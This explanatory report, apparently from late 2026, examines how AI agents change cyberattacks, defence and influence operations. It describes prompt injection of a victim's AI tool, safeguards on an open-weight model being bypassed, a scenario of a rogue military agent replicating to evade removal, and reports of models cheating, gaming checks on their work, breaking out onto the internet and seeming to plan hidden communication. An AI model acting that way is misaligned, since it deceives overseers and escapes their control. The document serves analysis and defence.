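The models produced candidates much faster than people could check them, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, so false alarms are not the main reason for the low number of reports. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without those firms' review, so some may be wrong.

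The later delay, between reporting a flaw and fixing it, is more serious for security, since maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* put the number of fixes at 97 in May. From then until November, maintainers fixed roughly 100 flaws a month. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take more than three years. The rate may well improve, but each patch must still be installed on the affected machines.

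Other counts give an even lower figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck found 217 entries in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. In an earlier review, VulnCheck found that the entries did not add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic then claimed, and that the company updated the ledger rarely and in bulk. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered three totals in November after finding duplicates. The exact number is uncertain, but by any of these counts most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

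This backlog does not directly help attackers, because the ledger hides the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends. But an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws independently and would not need a maintainer's agreement to use them.

### The case for the defenders

Large software companies have already used AI to repair their own products much faster. In June 2026, Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in two new versions of its Chrome browser, more than the 1,036 it fixed in the previous 23 versions combined. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that Google's internal AI tools helped. Chrome also installs most updates automatically, so Google controls nearly every step in fixing a flaw on users' machines.

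Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June update and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports more than 1,400 for October. More fixes make the software safer in the long run, but they also give users more to test and install.

A company can avoid that burden by finding the flaws before it releases the program. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes that defenders train agents to attack their own systems in closed, audited environments, then use what they learn to build agents that only defend. The company has the advantage at this stage because it has the source code and can test for months before an attacker sees the program. If agents remove old flaws faster than programmers and their AI tools add new ones, this should gradually favour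 defence.

Ordinary security controls also work against attackers who use AI. Separating a network's most important machines from the rest still protects them from an intruder whose agent has broken into an office computer. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), the former American cybersecurity official Matt Hartman recommends watching what agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Hartman was responding to incidents in which AI companies' own agents had broken out onto the internet, but the same measures apply to an intruder's agent. Because agents make so much noise inside networks, detection may be especially useful against them.

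Agents could also respond to an attack automatically, by cutting an infected computer off from the others. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity substation that a defensive system may have to isolate within milliseconds. According to the paper, such systems have little freedom in practice. Operators set the permitted responses in advance and normally forbid software to change safety equipment without a person's approval, because a mistaken response could itself cause a blackout.

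### Old systems, small utilities and volunteers

The defenders' best results come from companies that can pay for good tools and update their products remotely. Many of the systems that a society depends on lack these advantages. Some industrial equipment runs software whose maker no longer issues fixes. A small water company may have nobody who works on security full time. Much open-source software depends on volunteers, who may have only their spare time to deal with a long list of flaws found by AI.

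Suppose, in the patching example, that a tenth of the machines can never be patched. Even with a half-life of 5 days for the others, about 11 per cent of all machines are still unpatched on day 30, compared with less than 2 per cent if every machine can be patched. Faster patching cannot reduce the share below 10 per cent.

Such systems used to be safer than they looked because they were not worth a skilled attacker's time. Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents remove this protection. Suppose a criminal could extort $20,000 from a small utility. If each attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labour, one in four must succeed for the criminal to break even. If an agent makes each attempt for $50, one in 400 is enough. The $50 is close to the computing cost of the fastest run against the AI Security Institute's hardest network, though a real criminal would have other expenses. Their argument is about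 profit-seeking criminals. A state that wanted to disrupt an enemy's infrastructure in wartime would care less about profit, but it also has a limited number of skilled people.

Attackers can quickly exploit newly published flaws in open-source software such as OpenEMR, a free medical records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. VulnCheck published many new flaws in OpenEMR on 8 November 2026 and set up deliberately vulnerable copies in seven countries as decoys. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses.

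This evidence does not establish that the attackers used agents, and data from decoys cannot show how many real clinics lost data. But a clinic that needed a week to test and install the fix would have been too late. None of these flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so an organisation that used that list to decide what to patch first would have had no warning.

### When the victim's own AI becomes a way in

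Defenders who adopt agents also give attackers something new to attack. An AI tool that answers staff questions or manages files needs access to the company's systems. An intruder who takes over the tool can use that access, sometimes without breaking into anything else. One way to take over a tool is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the tool will read, such as an email or a web page. Markovic reports that Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. Half of those disclosed in 2026 were in programs that coordinate agents and connect them to other tools.

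In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes how the attackers prepared for months by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was the use of Binance's own AI tool, and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI. If he is right, the theft provides little evidence about how capable attackers' agents have become. It does show that a state's hackers can benefit from AI they neither built nor paid for, in this case because the victim had already connected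 it to its systems.

A company can still take the usual precautions, such as giving an AI tool access only to what its task requires, keeping it away from the systems that move money, and requiring a person to approve large transfers. Each makes the tool slower or less useful, so a company that adopts agents to keep up with faster attackers will be under pressure to relax these precautions.

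## Could agents make cyberattacks decisive between states, and who could use them?

States have nearly always used cyber weapons tactically, for a limited advantage in one place, even though officials and scholars have long called them strategic, which implies that they could change the outcome of a conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) attributes this gap to the difficulty of predicting an operation's effects, complex secrecy rules, and a shortage of people with the expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects agents to make cyber operations much more strategic, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

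By late 2026, the evidence supported his view about the experts more than his view about the other two obstacles. Agents could let a state attack many more targets at once, but such attacks would probably decide a conflict only alongside physical force, because victims can usually repair the damage quickly. The capability is also spreading, as open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking.

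### Prediction, secrecy and experts

A commander who wants to disable an air-defence network at a set hour needs to know whether a cyberattack will work, how long the effect will last and what else it will break. The answers depend on that network's software versions, settings and backups, and its administrators may change any of these the night before. An agent could help by mapping the network in detail, rehearsing the attack on a copy and checking for changes just before the real one.

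But agents add a new source of uncertainty because they choose their own actions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Irregular's tests of a Chinese model, which succeeded at multistage attacks but violated instructions in separate evaluations. According to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has shown that agents with flexible tools can exploit loopholes and game the checks on their work. A general who trusted such an agent's report that it had disabled air defences might send aircraft against defences that still worked. An attacker also cannot tell from a map of a power grid, however accurate, whether a blackout would make a government concede or fight harder.

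Agents do less to solve the problems that secrecy creates. Governments hide their access to foreign networks because a rival who discovers it can remove it. The officers who plan a campaign may therefore not know what their own cyber units can do. Better software does not change the rules about who may know. If one operator with agents can replace a team, fewer people need to know about an operation. But a state that rents a model reveals its activity to the company that runs it, as GTG-1002 did to Anthropic. To keep an operation secret, the state would need a capable model and enough computing power on its own classified networks.

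Agents help most with the shortage of experts. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the IAPS report, defines a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as one that can carry out operations that now need roughly tens of experienced hackers for several months and at least a million dollars. Its example is the theft of millions of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management. China's intelligence services carried out the theft over months, and it came to light in 2015.

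The article also cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment on Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine. Within weeks of the 2022 invasion, Russia used up its initial technical resources and its operators turned to much cruder methods. With agents, a state could keep up the pace for longer and run many copies at once against a whole sector, such as energy or banking. However, agents supply hacking skills more readily than an engineer's knowledge of a particular plant.

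### Why more attacks may not be enough

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches manually. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which served Ukraine's military, but Ukraine kept fighting. NotPetya was costly, but it did not force Ukraine to change its policy either.

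A simple calculation shows how much agents would have to change cyberattacks to make them decisive. Suppose a state can black out one regional power company a month, and engineers restore the power after six hours. The average number of companies without power at any moment is the number of attacks per month multiplied by the length of each blackout in months.

| Successful attacks per month | Length of each blackout | Average number of companies without power |
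|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 0.008 |
| 100 | 6 hours | 0.8 |
| 1,200 | 6 hours | 10 |
| 10 | 30 days | 10 |

Agents mainly increase the number of attacks. If each blackout lasts six hours, even a hundredfold increase leaves, on average, fewer than one company without power at any given time. Ten attacks a month that each destroyed equipment taking a month to replace would have as much effect as 1,200 six-hour blackouts, but destroying equipment requires engineering knowledge that agents supply less readily. Victims would also fix the flaws that the first attacks used, so the attacker could not count on the same success rate for long.

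Averages can hide the effect of timing, though. A state might use agents to gain access to fifty companies over several years, then shut them all down on one morning. Power might return by evening, but an army could cross a border before then. Just Security's article cites recent American operations in Iran and Venezuela as evidence that cyber operations are increasingly important in support of physical force. Agents could greatly expand this support, which is a more plausible way for them to affect the outcome of a war than a campaign of blackouts alone.

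### Could a military agent threaten infrastructure everywhere?

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that states will build fully autonomous agents to attack electricity, fuel and water systems, and that one of these agents could escape control and become nearly impossible to remove. Their argument depends on three premises: such an agent is feasible, states have reasons to build it, and it could copy itself faster than defenders could clean it up. Unlike many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, the argument does not depend on a superintelligent machine.

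They test **feasibility** against the seven stages of a cyberattack in a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. By mid-2025, AI tools could handle every stage on their own or nearly so, except the last, in which the attacker decides how and when to act on its objective. The specialised tools still lacked an "operations module" to direct them towards a goal. In their example, a government tells an agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent hacks the electoral commission and learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter lists a week before the vote, so it deletes the records eight days before the vote.

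This premise has held up well. In the 2026 cases and tests, agents linked stages of an attack with little or no help, although nobody has publicly shown that an agent can make such decisions for months inside a network that people are defending.

The premise about **incentives** is weaker. Dubber and Lazar point out that threatening infrastructure can be a cheap way to coerce a state. They suggest that a smaller state might want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the state's leaders or cut it off from the internet. But a deterrent works only if rivals know about it, and a state that revealed its hidden access would help them remove it. A state also has reason to fear its own weapon, since NotPetya spread back into Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the White House promises to adopt agents for "network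 defense and disruption", but this doesn't show that it would release one that spreads by itself.

The premise about removal matters most because it distinguishes a rogue agent from a rogue drone, which soon runs out of fuel. Dubber and Lazar describe an agent that splits its model into parts, stores each part on several machines and replaces any that defenders delete. They admit that slow and unreliable connections would limit such a system, and expect it to lag a few years behind current capability.

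Adaptable agents are harder to deploy than simple worms because they need more storage and computing power. WannaCry and NotPetya, which Dubber and Lazar cite as examples of the damage simple code can do, were only a few hundred kilobytes each and could run on ordinary office computers. The strongest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need expensive AI chips. Dubber and Lazar reply that an agent could put the full model only on idle clusters of these chips and leave tiny programs elsewhere. They also list several breaches in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without anyone noticing in time. But the clusters would be the agent's weak point, because there are far fewer of them than office computers and their owners, who pay for the electricity, might notice the extra use. Attackers could also use smaller models, some of which Google has already found in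 malware, but these are less capable.

Defenders can keep a rogue agent from doing much harm without finding every copy, by fixing the flaws it uses and keeping it away from important controls. Such an agent could still be a long and expensive nuisance, and dangerous to badly protected utilities. A worldwide catastrophe would require lasting damage to many utilities at once, which no cyberattack has yet caused. Engineers restored Ukraine's power after a cyberattack in 2015 by relying on manual control, which Dubber and Lazar want other countries to keep.

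### How the capability spreads

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model that Irregular later tested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, then delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past these safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

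Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model did not refuse any of the cyber tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it, and each successful attack on a simulated network cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

A second route is to misuse a model that somebody else runs. GTG-1002 did this with Claude Code, and Csernatoni and Pawlak report that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea have misused Google's Gemini. APT28, a Russian government hacking group, used an open model but reached it through the American company Hugging Face, so it could have lost its access as GTG-1002 did.

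Open-source attack frameworks such as CyberStrikeAI supply the tools and division of labour that a model needs to carry out an attack. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework in 2025, but a group with less skill can now download one and connect it to whichever model it can get.

The last route is to steal a closed model's weights. This would immediately give the thief the newest capabilities, possibly including those of models the company never released. The thief would still need the computing power to run them. Dubber and Lazar warn that somebody could rebuild a military agent from stolen weights alone. They compare this to what happened when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency and other attackers quickly adopted them.

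### What a lag of half a year gives defenders

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It based the estimate on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4, released in March with a score of 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with 162. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

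Other estimates are similar, although they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

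AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in cyber ability had narrowed from its 2025 range of 6 to 10 months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag was about the same in December, while both open-weight and frontier models had improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither could finish AISI's hardest network. The figures for general ability come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

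A lag measured in months can also hide how quickly a large gap closes. In a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro only four months later.

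The lag gives defenders time to use a strong model before most attackers have an equally strong one without safeguards. Anthropic used this time to let selected organisations find more than 10,000 flaws. But at the rate maintainers were fixing the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, they would complete only 600 to 700 fixes in six to seven months, a small part of the backlog. For defenders to finish in time, the lag would have to be several times longer or the repairs several times faster.

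The lag also gives no protection against the states and companies that already have the best closed models, and it protects only briefly against any given level of ability. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so any system that GLM-5.3 can break into stays vulnerable until someone fixes it.

Open weights help defenders too. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools of their own, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The release of GLM-5.3 also did not cause an immediate disaster. Lambert wrote in early October that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after the weights came out. After a wave of serious flaws later that month, which people called "Black October", he reconsidered but largely kept his view that the risk was accelerating rather than jumping (Lambert, 2026, *Was I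 wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

Lambert's example is an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,000. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. A month or two is also too short to judge espionage, since victims may not discover it for years.

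### Leading states, weaker states and criminals

Criminal groups have probably gained the most relative to what they could do before. Google warned in September 2026 that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026). Just Security's article suggests that a mid-level criminal group might eventually match skills that today only the US National Security Agency's elite hacking unit has. That is a forecast, but exploit_agent already shows that criminals or other non-state hackers may be able to automate attacks that used to need skilled staff.

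However, breaking into many systems does not necessarily have a strategic effect. A criminal who can break into a thousand companies will mostly want money. To turn the same access into an advantage in war, an attacker has to know which systems matter to the enemy, stay hidden until the right moment and have forces ready to exploit the disruption. The leading states can already do all three. They also have the most computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent.

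The evidence that agents would help weaker states is mixed. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that states with little cyber talent may increasingly be able to carry out sophisticated intrusions with a few operators and powerful agents. Even a poor government could afford the computing, at $42 for each successful attack, though real networks with active defenders would cost more to attack. A weaker state could steal secrets or disrupt a stronger rival's utilities in peacetime. But the best public evidence of states using powerful agents, the GTG-1002 campaign, comes from a group that was already highly capable. Agents may therefore narrow the gap in hacking skill between weak and strong states but leave most of the gap in military power.

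### Foreign models as a source of power

Most governments have no leading model of their own, so their defence depends on suppliers in the United States or China. A supplier's government can cut off access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the department lifted the order about two weeks later and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July.

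The order's legal basis was odd. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners. Allies lost access along with rivals. Such an order probably hurts allies more, because China has strong models of its own, while a European utility that relies on an American model to find flaws may have no equally good replacement.

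The American government also has power over the suppliers. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk when it refused to allow fully autonomous killing or mass surveillance of Americans. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europe cannot rely on American companies' safety commitments, because Washington may pressure the companies to weaken them. They recommend that Europe invest in its own AI defences and in the ability to recover quickly from attacks.

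Open-weight models reduce a government's dependence on foreign suppliers, because it can run them on its own machines and no supplier can later switch them off. The best ones are currently Chinese. A country that adopts one avoids the risk that an American order will cut off its access, but it still depends on China for the next version. It may also struggle to check whether the developer has trained the model to behave differently in certain situations. And it still needs AI chips, which few countries can make.

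## What do software agents change in information operations?

Software agents let a small team run many fake personas at once and answer anyone who replies. By late 2026, they had made covert campaigns much cheaper to build. But most of the campaigns that AI companies exposed had reached few real people, and nobody had publicly shown that any of them changed an election. Agents may achieve more through long private conversations than through mass posting, although researchers have tested such conversations mainly on volunteers.

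### The steps of an influence operation

Suppose a government wants voters in a neighbouring country to turn against a military alliance. Its operators first choose an audience, perhaps farmers who already distrust the capital. They then create personas, fake people with names, photographs and histories, and give them accounts that post about ordinary life for some weeks so that they do not look new. They write messages and spread them through the fake accounts, paid influencers, adverts or news sites. Finally, they measure the response and change what did not work.

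Operators first used language models to write content, and now use them at every step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an election platform for Malaysia that investigators traced to a technology company in Istanbul. Its operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 constituencies from census and electoral data. The platform also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, with software that made each account look established before use. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that produced fake news in fixed batches, and a second program scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube up to a month ahead.

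People still set the aims and supplied the main messages. The Malaysian platform's dashboards were also unreliable as a measure of reach. They counted likes and views from the platform's own fake accounts, so a high count did not show that any Malaysian had read the posts.

### From a text generator to a group of agents

A text generator produces text only when prompted. In a Kenyan campaign, the operator asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public comment. If a voter replied to one of them, the model would not receive the reply unless somebody pasted it into a new prompt.

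An agent that runs a persona keeps a record of who it is pretending to be and what it has already said. It reads the replies and decides what to post next. Several such agents can pursue one goal while each writes in its own style. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in January 2026, call this a malicious AI swarm if the agents:

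- keep lasting identities and memories
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to replies and to the platform
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

The closest documented case is an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. The operators shared an agent platform whose long-term memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. They had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological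 profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

The system did much more than generate text, but a committee still approved material. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond the movement's own media and amplifier accounts. A state's intelligence service could build the same system with more money and better information about its targets.

### The false appearance of consensus

Schroeder and colleagues worry most that a swarm could change people's idea of what everyone else thinks. They argue that people update their opinions based more on their peers' views than on evidence. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people in an online discussion support a policy and 70 oppose it. If an operator adds 60 personas who support it, supporters make up 90 of 160 voices, or 56 per cent. A newcomer now sees a majority in favour, although no real person has changed their mind yet.

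The newcomer also overestimates how much evidence the agreement provides. The average of many independent judgements is often more accurate than an expert's judgement because individual errors cancel out. Sixty personas run by one operator express only one judgement, so their errors do not cancel, but a reader who thinks they are independent people will count sixty judgements. An operator could use the same technique to make harassment of a journalist or dissident look like public anger.

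Accounts in older bot networks posted similar text at similar times, and detection software mostly looks for that pattern. Software agents can vary the slang, opinions and posting hours from account to account. They could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that get the best response.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They expect the size of the effect to depend on platforms' designs and business incentives, and they note that people may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets. Their paper explains how a swarm could work but does not measure one in use.

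### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies from 2025 tested whether a conversation with AI can change political views.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model had smaller effects. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

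The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model pushed to make more factual claims runs out of true ones.

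In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. In the United States, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points. These effects were larger than researchers usually find for political advertising, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

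Models have also been more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of ordinary participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

However, participants in an experiment differ from social media users in ways that affect the result. Participants have agreed to the conversation and are usually paid for it, while users can ignore a stranger's message or block the account. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. A warning may put people on guard, in which case a disguised agent would persuade them more easily. But users who came to suspect that an account was fake might trust nothing it had said. Experiments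 also leave out friends, news reports and the other side's campaign, all of which compete with the agent in real life.

Both 2025 studies measured the effect of a single conversation, and neither tested a swarm. A swarm's main advantage is supposed to be creating the impression, over months, that many people agree.

### Campaigns linked to states

AI companies' published reports contain three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse: output (how much a campaign produced), reach (how many real people saw it), and effect (what those people then believed or did). OpenAI and Anthropic grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spread, from one (a single community on one platform) to six. Because the scale measures spread, even a high grade does not show that a campaign changed anyone's mind.

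The largest Chinese effort in these reports became known because one user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement, which called the work "cyber special operations". According to the status reports, 300 operators worked on the effort in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. In October 2025, the user also asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but a later status report suggests the operation went ahead without it. OpenAI found matching hashtags and videos online, but they had attracted little interest. By late November, no video on one YouTube channel had more than four views.

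The same reports describe pressure on Chinese dissidents abroad, including fake obituaries, impostor accounts and false complaints meant to get their real accounts closed. Some of the reports claimed that dissidents had posted less or given up, which OpenAI could not confirm. View counts are a poor measure of this kind of campaign because intimidating one person does not require a large audience.

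Other campaigns used other people's work to appear credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed expert institute in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT only to promote the site and built most of the fake institute by other means.

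| Campaign | Output | Measured reach | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations", one unit | Over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms | Under 150 posts had more than 300 shares or comments | Operators' unconfirmed claims about dissidents |
| Russian-run expert institute | A website, social media posts and a group of Telegram channels | Few views for most posts; generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | None published |
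| French advertising agency's fake news network, clients unknown | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little engagement | None published |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | None published |

The radio station is part of a wider pattern. Anthropic found that content reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed it, and that most other content drew little or no authentic engagement. Google reported in May 2026 that AI had not given influence campaigns any breakthrough capability, repeating a February finding by its Threat Intelligence Group. The May report did identify a suspected technical advance by the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload, which appears to have cloned real journalists' voices for fake news videos.

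These reports are incomplete. A company can see how people use its own models, and it sometimes closes an account before the campaign has built an audience. The Chinese teams apparently relied mostly on open-weight models that they ran themselves, which no American company could monitor. The known campaigns may therefore be less successful than the unknown ones.

### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed some of its internal documents. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, report that the company collects social media data, builds profiles of its targets and uses the profiles to engage them through adaptive AI personas. This is close to what Schroeder and colleagues describe, and it suggests that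 at least one Chinese company was working towards such a system before their paper appeared in *Science*.

DiMolfetta's *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* reports that the company had profiles of at least 117 sitting American lawmakers and more than 2,000 other public figures. The researchers also say it ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan (Defense One, 2025). The documents indicate that it worked with Chinese intelligence, party and military bodies, but there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it.

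A profile of someone does not prove that anyone contacted them. Much of what the documents say about the system's power comes from a company with a product to sell. In a discussion on Lawfare, the researchers acknowledged that it is hard to measure whether such campaigns work. In the persuasion experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, which is another reason to doubt the value of detailed profiles. Profiles could still help an operator decide whom to approach and which of a lawmaker's contacts to imitate.

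### Is distribution the real limit?

Sceptics argue that states could already hire people to write propaganda, and that their difficulty was getting strangers to notice it and trust the source. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. FDD (2025), a policy brief from an American think tank, concluded that AI had not significantly transformed foreign influence operations before the 2024 US election.

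OpenAI came across something close to a controlled test. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different accounts posted one each. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but the result fits the sceptics' view that the audience matters more than the text.

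The experiments do not refute this view, because the researchers had already secured the participants' attention, which a real campaign has to win. Suppose agents contact a million voters and one in 50 holds a full conversation. If each conversation moves a voter by 4 points and a third of that remains after a month, the average shift across the million is 0.02 × 4 × 1/3, or about 0.03 points. If all of them held a full conversation, the average shift would be about 1.3 points. The operator would gain much more from finding people willing to talk than from using a more persuasive model.

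Agents may also make it easier to win attention and trust. They might be able to keep ten thousand friendly accounts active for two years, which a human team cannot do, and some members of a hobby group would eventually trust a persona that had been helpful for that long. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese team that had already planned believable "daily life" personas, repeated tests of topics and formats, and backup accounts. The team's posts, which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, got almost no response.

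An operation can also spread false stories without attracting many human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed mainly at programs that collect training data for language models. If a model learns the false stories, a chatbot may later repeat them to people who already trust it.

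So far the evidence on mass posting favours the sceptics. There is much less evidence about long-running personas and private conversations, partly because outsiders cannot see them and partly because agents have only recently become able to run them.

### Moltbook and the problem of telling agents from people

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was supposed to let only AI agents post while people watched. Within days it claimed to have about 1.5 million agents. People shared screenshots in which agents seemed to be founding a religion or plotting to talk where humans could not read their messages, and some observers took these as signs that the agents were acting independently.

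The security company Wiz then found that the site's database was open to outsiders. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site also had no reliable way to check whether a poster was an agent, so people could pose as agents. Readers could not tell which of the strange posts came from agents acting by themselves, which from agents following their owners' instructions, and which from people.

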